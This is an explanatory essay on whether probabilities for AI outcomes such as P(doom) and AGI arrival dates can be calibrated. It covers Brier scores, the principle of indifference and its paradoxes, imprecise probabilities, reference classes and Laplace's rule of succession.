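# Whether Expert and Market Probabilities for AI Outcomes Are Calibrated

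## What it means for an AI forecast to be calibrated

Researchers, professional forecasters, executives and traders attach probabilities to the future of artificial intelligence. Some are about when AI systems will match human workers. Others are about whether advanced AI will turn out well for humanity or end in catastrophe, and the press often calls these P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Calibration is the usual test of whether a reader can take such probabilities at face value. A source is calibrated if a fifth of the events to which it gives a 20% probability happen, and the same match holds at 5%, 70% and every other probability.

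Forecasters often give different probabilities for the same AI outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

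An outsider cannot use credentials to choose between the experts' probability and the superforecasters', because the experts know more about AI and the superforecasters know more about forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds no empirical basis for giving one kind of expertise more weight than the other. That leaves each group's track record, but it is hard to see how anyone could have a track record on human extinction.

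### Arrival and outcome

"What will happen with AI?" can be an arrival question, about whether or when AI will reach a stated capability or economic effect, or an outcome question, about whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly for humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, also regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters about both. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

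The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The panel's median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

One person can easily be bullish about arrival and gloomy about the outcome. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, a remark that Harford (2026) discusses in *The problem with P(doom)*. Nobody can coherently hold that view without giving at least as high a probability to the arrival, within the same decade, of AI that is able to kill everyone. For any disaster that needs advanced AI first, the two questions combine by multiplication:

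P(disaster) = P(arrival) × P(disaster, given arrival)

Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving and disaster a 50% chance if it does. Another gives arrival a 50% chance and disaster a 10% chance after that. Both state a P(doom) of 5%, the product of the two probabilities, even though they disagree widely on each one. If advanced AI then arrives, the first forecaster's P(doom) rises to 50% and the second's to only 10%. P(doom) alone doesn't show which estimates produced it, and a good record on arrival questions would be evidence about only one of the two probabilities.

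### Probability as degree of belief

Some probabilities come from counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against P(doom), contrasts P(doom) with Graunt's figure because no comparable records exist for extinctions caused by AI. The 3% and the 0.38% are degrees of belief, which measure how confident a person is in a claim, given what that person knows.

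Degrees of belief still have to obey rules. They must be consistent with one another (extinction by 2050 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100), and they must respond to evidence in the right proportion. Bayes' rule gives the proportion. The probability a person holds before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

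new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI will do most office work by 2035. A test result then appears that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The forecaster's new odds are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. A colleague who started at 1%, or 1 to 99, and reads the result the same way moves to 3 to 99, or about 3%.

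The two forecasters disagree because they started from different prior probabilities, not because either made an arithmetic mistake. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which prior to use. One old proposal, the principle of indifference, gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. To judge whose probabilities to trust, a reader has to compare each forecaster's earlier probabilities with what happened.

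### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster who states 20% on each of 100 questions is perfectly calibrated at 20% if 20 of the events happen. The Brier score also measures accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Result | Number of forecasts | Gap | Squared gap | Total |
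|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 20 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 12.8 |
| Event did not happen | 80 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| All | 100 | | | 16.0 |

Dividing 16 by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also uses 0.25 as a baseline.

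If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q, so stating q gives the lowest expected score, which is the best one. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that rewarded honesty in this way. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing ways of grading weather forecasts tempted forecasters to aim for a better grade instead of stating what they thought.

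Calibration and accuracy come apart, though, as four imaginary forecasters show. They face the same 100 questions, and again 20 of the events happen.

| Stated probabilities | Events that happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 20 of 100 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 80% on 20 questions, 5% on the other 80 | 16 of 20, and 4 of 80 | Yes | 0.07 |
| 100% on the same 20 questions, 0% on the other 80 | 16 of 20, and 4 of 80 | No | 0.08 |
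| 50% on every question | 20 of 100 | No | 0.25 |

The forecaster who always states 20% knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of the events. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. This makes grading forecasters harder. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that when most events in a set are improbable, reciting the base rate can produce better calibration than a real attempt at prediction. Brier made a similar point with ten rain forecasts from a period when rain fell three times. On the modern scale, which is half the original one, the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Repeating "30%" ten times would have been perfectly calibrated but would have received a worse score of 0.21.

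The forecaster who gives only 0% or 100% has the opposite problem, a good score with poor calibration. Their Brier score of 0.08 is excellent, half that of the forecaster who always gives the base rate. But four events happened that they had called impossible, and anyone who skipped insurance on that advice would have lost money. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore reports calibration error separately from the Brier score. To calculate it, the paper sorts forecasts into ten bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and measures the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the bin.

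Brier had already compared forecasts with events in this way, using 85 rain forecasts grouped into five bins. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasters had some skill, since rain became more frequent as their stated probabilities rose, but a reader needed to lower the high ones before acting on them.

Both measures barely register large relative errors at the low end of the scale, where most forecasts of extinction sit. The figures 0.38% and 3% fall into the same bottom bin. If a class of events happens 3% of the time and a forecaster always says 0.38%, the forecast is too low by a factor of about eight. Yet the calibration error is only 2.6 percentage points, which would look respectable on any leaderboard, and the expected Brier score is 0.0298, against 0.0291 for someone who states the true rate.

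### One number has no calibration

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, or of the habits of the person who made them, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single forecast of 3% is calibrated. As the Cosmos Institute puts it, when a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has said 17% about many other things, and roughly 17% of those happened. The ceasefire's outcome alone can't show whether the 17% was right or wrong.

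The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how little evidence a single result can provide. Suppose humanity is still here at the end of 2100. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so the likelihood ratio is 99.62 divided by 97, or about 1.03. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would then favour the superforecasters' forecast by 50.7% to 49.3%.

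A hundred independent events would distinguish a 3% forecast from a 0.38% forecast far better than a single event could. If each event had a 3% chance, the probability that none would happen is about 5%. If each had a 0.38% chance, it is about 68%. Seeing none happen would therefore favour the lower figure by roughly 14 to 1. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way because there is only one human species.

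### When a record carries over

A reader can treat a source as calibrated on a new question if the source has answered many similar questions that have since resolved (reached a known answer), and if someone will observe and score the new outcome. The last condition matters because no record on that kind of question can build up without it, although a forecast can be sound even if nobody checks it.

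Forecasters have no track record on AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote, and that most old predictions about it were informal, had vague targets and were not tracked. Forecasters can accumulate resolved questions on nearer milestones, such as test scores or spending on computer chips, but the number of questions can overstate the evidence. Fifty questions that all depend on whether AI progress speeds up are closer to one question than to fifty, and a forecaster who guessed the speed correctly will look skilled on all of them.

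Similarity is harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues note that a person may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a given score by next year but badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level intelligence. AI forecasters are an example of how skill on one kind of question can fail to carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best of them now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. When researchers tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if this party wins, how likely is a market crash?"), those systems did significantly worse. That change in format is small compared with the difference between forecasting an election and forecasting human extinction.

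The tournament gives a more direct test. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved short-range questions with their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. The accurate forecasters did not cluster near 3% or 0.38%, so their short-range record gives an outsider no reason to prefer either number. Karger and colleagues also give a reason to expect problems with long-range forecasts. Participants who worried most about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where errors would soon be exposed and could embarrass them.

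Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be graded later, for instance if most of an expert panel agrees in 2050 that it exists. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to grade the forecasts. Harford observes that the usual way to test a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Any record that survives will show zero human extinctions, however large the danger was, so forecasters who said 0% will score best.

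One way around this is to forecast smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the chances of various catastrophes. Harford says these range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People would be alive to observe most of these events, and Harford thinks we may learn something about the larger ones from the smaller ones.

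Skill at forecasting small AI disasters may carry over to large ones, but only if both come about in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that past cases are a good guide only to the extent that the process behind them resembles the one behind the new case. They see no reference class for AI extinction, meaning no set of past cases whose frequencies could supply an estimate. The survey panel expected AI-driven disasters on the scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Someone who predicts those disasters well understands risks such as power grid failures, but perhaps not much about how humans could lose control of a superhuman system.

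A coherent person who gives a P(doom) of 30% also has views about what should happen along the way, such as whether safety training will keep working as models grow more capable. If those views publicly turn out to be wrong, Bayes' rule requires the person to revise the 30%. The Cosmos Institute therefore goes too far when it argues that a P(doom) carries no information about the world because no observation could show it to be wrong. Its narrower complaint is stronger: no tested model connects such intermediate findings to extinction, so nobody can check how much the 30% should change.

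When these conditions fail, nobody can use a track record to detect a badly chosen prior, and the likelihood ratios of new evidence are disputed or close to 1. The final probability then stays near the prior, so a reader who adopts 3% or 0.38% is mostly adopting the forecaster's prior over possible futures.

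## Why no uniform distribution over AI outcomes is neutral

Equal probabilities don't give a neutral prior for AI outcomes, because they depend on a partition, which is a way of dividing the possible outcomes into separate cases that together cover everything. A reader who doesn't want to adopt any forecaster's prior might start at 50% that advanced AI will turn out well, since nobody knows whether it will, and let evidence move the number from there. But the future of AI can be divided in many ways that lead to very different priors, and not knowing the outcome gives no reason to prefer one of them.

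### Where equal probabilities work

The 50% comes from the principle of indifference. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) traces this principle to the idea that any difference in belief needs a reason. The principle gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, and the ace of spades a 1/52 chance of being on top of a pack of cards. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) points out that people are willing to bet money on poker odds worked out this way.

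The principle can also predict less obvious things. Suppose you drop a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If every angle and every distance from the nearest line is equally probable, the needle should land across a line with probability 1/π, or about 32% of the time. The French naturalist Buffon worked this out in the eighteenth century, and van Fraassen reports in *Indifference* that later experiments agreed very well with his result.

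The principle of indifference suits dice and cards because people already know a lot about them. A card player knows that the pack holds 52 cards and that someone has shuffled it. Filomeno, in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?*, notes that the 1/52 probability of drawing a given card depends on proper shuffling. If aces kept turning up, the players would suspect the dealer before they doubted the arithmetic. No process like shuffling makes the possible futures of AI equally likely.

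### How the partition changes the answer

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, also saw that it could give contradictory probabilities. In his example, which Norton repeats, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle gives France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we can also list the options as France and the British Isles, and the principle then gives France 1/2.

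The same thing happens with outcome questions about AI. If the two possibilities are a good future and a bad one, a bad one gets 50%. A pessimist might list four: humanity flourishes, dies out, survives under the control of AI, or survives under a dictator who controls the AI. Three of the four are bad, so the probability of a bad future is 75%. An optimist's four might be great abundance, modest gains, little change and catastrophe, which brings it down to 25%. The pessimist and the optimist may know exactly the same things about AI. (The choice of list matters in practice too, because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options a question offers.)

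Choosing the most detailed list of outcomes doesn't make a uniform distribution neutral, because any list can be made more detailed. Anyone can split extinction into extinction by engineered pathogen and extinction by war, or split abundance into a dozen kinds of abundance, and each split changes the total probability that a uniform distribution gives to extinction.

Measuring outcomes instead of listing them doesn't make a uniform distribution neutral. In van Fraassen's best-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides at most 1 metre long, and we know nothing else about them. How probable is it that the next cube has a side under half a metre?

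| Quantity treated as uniform | Full range | Range for sides under half a metre | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 m | 0 to 1/2 m | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 m² | 0 to 1/4 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 m³ | 0 to 1/8 m³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes. A cube has a side under half a metre exactly when its volume is under an eighth of a cubic metre. Someone who spreads probability evenly over side lengths therefore spreads it unevenly over volumes, expecting half of the cubes to fall in the bottom eighth of the volume range.

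The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published geometric puzzles of this kind in 1889. The most famous involves an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle with its corners on the edge. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two ends fall at random around the edge, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

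For AI, one natural quantity is the number of humans alive afterwards. Suppose it is uniformly distributed from zero to a trillion, which could be the population of a future civilisation spread over many planets. Extinction is then one of a trillion and one equally likely outcomes, so its probability is about one in a trillion. The probability that fewer than 8 billion people (roughly today's population) are alive is only 0.8%.

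Van Fraassen points out that the classical principle also requires treating events as independent when there is no reason to think they are connected. If each of 8 billion people has a 50% chance of surviving advanced AI, independently of everyone else, about half of them survive. The probability that everyone dies is then even smaller, a decimal with some 2.4 billion zeros after the point. This figure is absurd only because we know that a catastrophe kills many people through the same cause, so someone who was truly ignorant would have no reason to object to it.

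Questions about when AGI will arrive have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away and knows nothing else about the date.

| Quantity treated as uniform | Probability of AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in years | 9% | about 50 years |
| Logarithm of the wait | 50% | 10 years |
| Speed of progress (1 divided by the wait) | 91% | about 2 years |

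If the wait is uniform, the range from 1 to 10 years contains 9 of the 99 possible years. If its logarithm is uniform, that range is as probable as the range from 10 to 100 years, because each covers a tenfold increase. The last row uses the share of the remaining distance that researchers cover each year, which is 1% if the wait is 100 years and 100% if it is one year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions a similar inverse pair in climate science, the time that ice stays in clouds and the rate at which it falls, which describe essentially the same part of the climate system.

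The endpoints matter as well. If the longest possible wait is 1,000 years instead of 100, the 9% falls to 0.9% and the 50% to 33%. With no longest wait, there is no uniform distribution over years, because giving every year the same positive probability would make the total exceed 1.

### Attempts to repair the principle

Jaynes, a physicist, thought critics had judged the principle unfairly, though he agreed that people go wrong when they use intuition to decide which events are equally probable. He proposed comparing whole problems instead, and giving two problems the same answer if they leave a person in the same state of knowledge. Bertrand's puzzle doesn't specify the size or position of the circle, so if it has an answer at all, that answer must stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves. Jaynes calculated that only the 1/2 solution meets this requirement. He and a colleague then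 tossed broom straws at a 5-inch circle on the floor, and the chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the calculation relies on a hidden assumption that a chord is part of a long straw that lands without regard to the circle. Drory imagines other ways of selecting a chord and derives probabilities of 1/3 and 1/4 from the same symmetries. The experiment therefore confirmed a fact about tossed straws, and selecting chords differently could give a different result.

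For quantities that can't be negative, the method often yields a definite prior. If the unit of measurement is irrelevant, so that the prior should have the same form in years and in months, then the logarithm of the quantity must be uniformly distributed. This resolves the cube factory paradox, as long as the range of sizes excludes zero, because the logarithm of a cube's volume is three times the logarithm of its side, and the factor of three cancels when we calculate a probability. It also gives 50% whether we start from the wait for AGI or the speed of progress.

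The 50% in the middle row of the AGI table depends on two further assumptions. The first is that no length of time is special, but anyone who knows how long it takes to build a data centre or train a model has some idea which waits are short. Norton also doubts that changing units leaves people in the same state of knowledge, because an observer who measures in minutes and another who measures in seconds both know whose numbers are larger. The second assumption is that time should be measured from today. AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop in 1956. If the forecaster instead makes the logarithm of the time since 1956 uniform over the same hundred-year window, the probability of AGI within ten years is only 14%.

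The method fails completely for some quantities. Jaynes admitted that he couldn't apply it unambiguously to an old puzzle about a mixture of wine and water, and van Fraassen shows how it produces contradictory answers there. In an AI version of the puzzle, suppose AI will do between 10% and 90% of office work in 2035. The probability that AI does at least half is 27% if we make the logarithm of AI's share uniform, 73% if we use the logarithm of the human share, and 50% if we use the logarithm of the ratio of human work to AI work.

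Another repair, which Jaynes also championed, is maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The rule is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what is known, to avoid assuming information one doesn't have. When only the list of outcomes is known, these probabilities are equal. A bad future therefore still gets 50% on the list of two and 75% on the pessimist's list of four.

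Adding information helps only a little. Suppose good evidence puts the probability of AGI by 2050 at 60%. Maximum entropy divides that 60% equally among the outcomes that could follow. The probability that AGI arrives and things go badly is then 30% on the list of two, where one outcome is bad, and 45% on the pessimist's list, where three-quarters of them are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximum entropy depends on seemingly arbitrary choices about the language used to describe a situation. Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends the method, replies that a choice of language encodes some of our evidence. This is plausible for cards, since the words for suits and ranks match real differences between the cards, but less so for the future of AI, where optimists and pessimists would list different possible outcomes.

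Simplicity is a third way to choose. Schwarz observes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the tricky part of the principle of indifference is explaining which propositions are similar enough to deserve equal probability. The best-known formal use of simplicity weights hypotheses by length instead of treating them as equally probable. It counts the binary digits a computer program needs to state each hypothesis and halves the prior for every extra digit. A hypothesis that needs ten more digits than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable.

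A prior that favors simpler hypotheses assumes that they are more often true, and that some programming language is the right one for measuring simplicity. Someone could design a language in which "humans flourish" is a single command and "humans die out" takes a page, or the reverse. Counting arguments about AI goals, which infer danger from the claim that few possible goals are friendly, need a similar choice. Switching languages changes the prior odds by a limited factor, so enough evidence would outweigh the difference, but there are no past cases of advanced AI turning out well or badly to supply that evidence.

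### The case for indifference

The principle of indifference still has defenders. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that its critics blame the wrong step. In the cube factory example, we assumed that our evidence supports a small side exactly as well as a large one, and that it supports each eighth of the volume range equally. Small cubes fill the first eighth and large cubes fill the other seven. Together, the two assumptions imply that the evidence supports the second eighth exactly as well as it supports the second to eighth combined, which can't be right. We reach this contradiction without assigning any probabilities, so at least one of our judgements about the evidence was mistaken, and the principle may be fine.

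I find no obvious flaw in that logic, but it doesn't help much in practice.

 

The forecaster still can't tell which judgement was mistaken. Being undecided is also different from judging two things equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for the difference. Slightly improving one of two options breaks a tie between equals, but it can leave an undecided person undecided. Many people who say 50% about the outcome of AI may be undecided.

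Another defence of equal probabilities appeals to accuracy. Filomeno summarises an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that, for someone in a state of ignorance, equal probabilities minimise the worst possible inaccuracy. On a yes-or-no question, for example, stating 50% guarantees a Brier score of 0.25, while stating 70% risks 0.49, so a cautious forecaster will choose 50%.

But the forecast that limits the worst possible score also depends on how the outcomes are divided. Over the pessimist's four outcomes, three of which are bad, that forecast gives each outcome 25%, so a bad future gets 75%. If the future turns out well, the forecaster scores 0.56 on the original good-or-bad question, more than twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have guaranteed.

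Filomeno accepts equal probabilities for a puzzle about the laws of nature, partly because the theory involved specifies exactly which universes are possible. Someone in total ignorance may list impossible outcomes or leave out possible ones, and AI forecasters are closer to that position. Filomeno also concedes that even defenders of equal probabilities must admit that suspending judgement is more cautious.

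### Ranges and suspended judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and many philosophers think a sensible person wouldn't have one.

Imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of probabilities. The set is like the range of answers from a committee whose members each have their own prior and follow Bayes' rule. Assigning a single probability of 50% to both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias would hide the difference between them. With a set of probabilities, the fair coin gets exactly 50%, while the other might get everything from 0 to 100%.

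Norton goes further and argues that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. On this view, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in extinction, in loss of control, and in "extinction or loss of control". But the probability of "one or the other" has to be the sum of the two, which is larger than either unless one of them is zero.

A committee whose members hold every possible prior avoids favouring any partition, but it can't learn, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose its members' probabilities that advanced AI will end badly cover everything between 0 and 1, and they then see evidence for a bad outcome with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A member who started at 50% moves to 99.9%, one who started at one in a million moves to 0.1%, and one who started at one in a billion moves to one in a million. However strong the evidence is, some members started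 low enough to stay near 0, so the range still runs from 0 to 1.

Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia, where evidence fails to narrow the range of probabilities, is the right response to complete ignorance, because someone with no idea how one fact bears on another has no basis for learning. A more selective committee of starting views can learn from evidence. Suppose the members' starting probabilities of heads for a coin of unknown bias cover every value between 0 and 1, and each member gives that starting view the same weight as two tosses. Their probabilities would range from 58% to 75% after 10 tosses with 7 heads, and from 69% to 71% after 100 tosses with 70 heads.

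The range narrows because the set excludes priors that respond too slowly to evidence, and that exclusion is an assumption. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains that people often adopt ranges to respect the evidence, by including every prior compatible with it. Excluding the slow priors seems to go beyond the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma: if the priors are chosen on the evidence alone, the range fails to narrow, and the ways of fixing this appear to conflict with the demand that beliefs reflect only evidence. In any case, the arrival of advanced AI offers no repeated trials, like coin tosses, that could narrow the range.

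Ranges also make decisions harder. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent an AI disaster that does $50 billion of damage. On average, it pays for itself if the disaster's probability is above 2%. The measure is therefore worth buying if the range is 3% to 5%. A range of 1% to 5% leaves the decision open, and a range of 0 to 100% would leave it open at any price below $50 billion. A government could act on the highest probability in its range, but with a range of 0 to 100% it would then pay up to $50 billion for the measure, as if the disaster were certain. Bradley favours imprecise probabilities but concludes, in a thesis that applies them to climate policy, that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

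But hardly anyone is that ignorant about AI. Most people would pay a cent for a ticket worth a billion dollars if AGI exists by 2050, so their range of probabilities for that claim must start above zero.

### Some priors are still worse than others

A uniform prior over good and bad futures, or over the years until AGI, is a substantive assumption about AI. Someone who starts at 50% "because we don't know" needs to defend that choice as much as someone who starts at 3%. This doesn't mean that all priors are equally good.

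Bradley describes a prior that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each of its first two tosses but becomes almost certain of tails on the second if the first lands heads. This prior is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability, but it would be a terrible guide to an ordinary coin. The prior that treats 8 billion deaths as independent events is also coherent, but anyone who knows about pandemics has a reason to reject it, because a single pandemic can kill many people.

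Past experience can also count against an arrival prior. A forecaster could have started in 1956 with a log-uniform prior on the wait for AGI, from 1 to 100 years, and returned to the same prior every ten years. By 2006, this forecaster would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a decade six times, and been wrong every time. If 50% had been the right probability each time, the chance of six misses in a row would have been 1 in 64.

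## Building a starting probability from past technologies

Many forecasters who reject equal probabilities start from history. They count how often similar events have happened, or measure how long similar projects took, and use the result to set a prior. Advanced AI has no close precedent, so forecasters have to decide which past events resemble it. For human extinction, that decision can change the prior a thousandfold.

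### Choosing a reference class

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff worked out what several reference classes imply about superhuman AGI. Depending on how one interprets and combines these classes, the prior probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The prior for the share of humanity's resources that AGI will control ranges from 5% to 60%.

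Five classes bear on extinction. The percentages below are weighted averages of the estimates within each class, for the first fifty years of AGI.

| Reference class | Past cases | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Animals that died out after humans or other capable species appeared | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Technologies that people could have feared would end humanity | 3.9% |
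| Product defects | Safety failures in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| AI accidents so far | Deaths in a database of AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0.005% |

The top figure is more than a thousand times the bottom one, and both can be defended. People who worry about AI often compare humans facing AGI to gorillas facing humans. If intelligent machines would tend to seize resources, intelligent animals should have done the same, so the history of animals is a test of the idea. Asteroids and supernovae belong on the list because people have argued that they, like AGI, could end humanity. But killing every human by accident is very hard, and asteroids and supernovae have no goals. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the bottom figure to be too low for AGI, which could pursue goals.

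Within each class, the probability also depends on which cases are counted. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the chance of extinction is 50%. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also clever, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other ape has wiped out another species. The same extinctions give 6.25% when averaged over the eight living species of great ape, and 0.11% when averaged over 450 species of primate.

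Combining the classes requires choosing weights. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species and the next most to other extinction threats, and described the weights as judgement calls. Using only those two classes, equal weights would give a starting probability of 3.3%, while 10% on species and 90% on other threats would give 0.7%.

The type of average also matters. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. With the same classes and weights, Freitas-Groff gets 3.75% from an arithmetic mean and 0.03% from a geometric mean. Some forecasters prefer geometric means for pooling several people's opinions. But if a forecaster thinks one of the classes is the right guide and doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is the correct one under the rules of probability.

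The estimates for control over resources are closer together. New species took a weighted average of about 6% of available resources. Governments and corporations, which one could see as superhuman intelligences made of people, hold about 20%, and extrapolating automation gives AI about 31% of the economy. A fourth figure, the 14% chance that a major invention transforms society, is a probability rather than a share of resources. None of these figures measures harm, since AGI could run much of the economy and leave people better off.

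No threatening invention has killed everyone, so the plain frequency for this reference class is zero. Freitas-Groff instead estimates the probability for a new invention as 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of inventions humanity has survived. Grouping them into about nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting about 81 inventions separately gives 0.6%. The formula is closely related to an eighteenth-century rule for events that have never happened. Forecasters also use that rule for questions about when a technology will arrive.

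### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies Laplace's method to AGI. It estimates the chance that researchers will build AGI next year, given that they have tried since 1956 and failed every year.

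Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule therefore weights each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of success next year is the weighted average of p. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this is:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

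Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) offers an easy way to remember the result, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the start of the real record and then take the share of successes.

After 70 years of failed attempts to build AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a reasonable-sounding 1/72, or 1.4%, chance of success in the next year and a 12% chance in the next ten. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The first-year figure is too high, since hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly.

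The uniform prior over p causes this problem. It is no more neutral than a uniform prior over outcomes, and it makes early forecasts depend on the length of a trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the 91% falls to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%. This dependence shrinks as failures accumulate. After 70 years without a success, monthly trials give 12.5% for the next decade and yearly trials give 12.3%.

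Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which expresses how hard the problem looked before anyone had tried. The chance of success after n failures is then:

1/(1/f + n)

Setting f to 1/2 recovers Laplace's rule. A smaller f puts more initial weight on low values of p, in proportion to (1 − p)^(1/f − 2). A forecaster who starts at 1/300 gets the same probabilities as one who uses Laplace's rule and had already seen 298 years of failure before 1956.

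| First-trial probability | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72, or 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120, or 0.8% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 1/370, or 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3070, or 0.03% | 0.3% |

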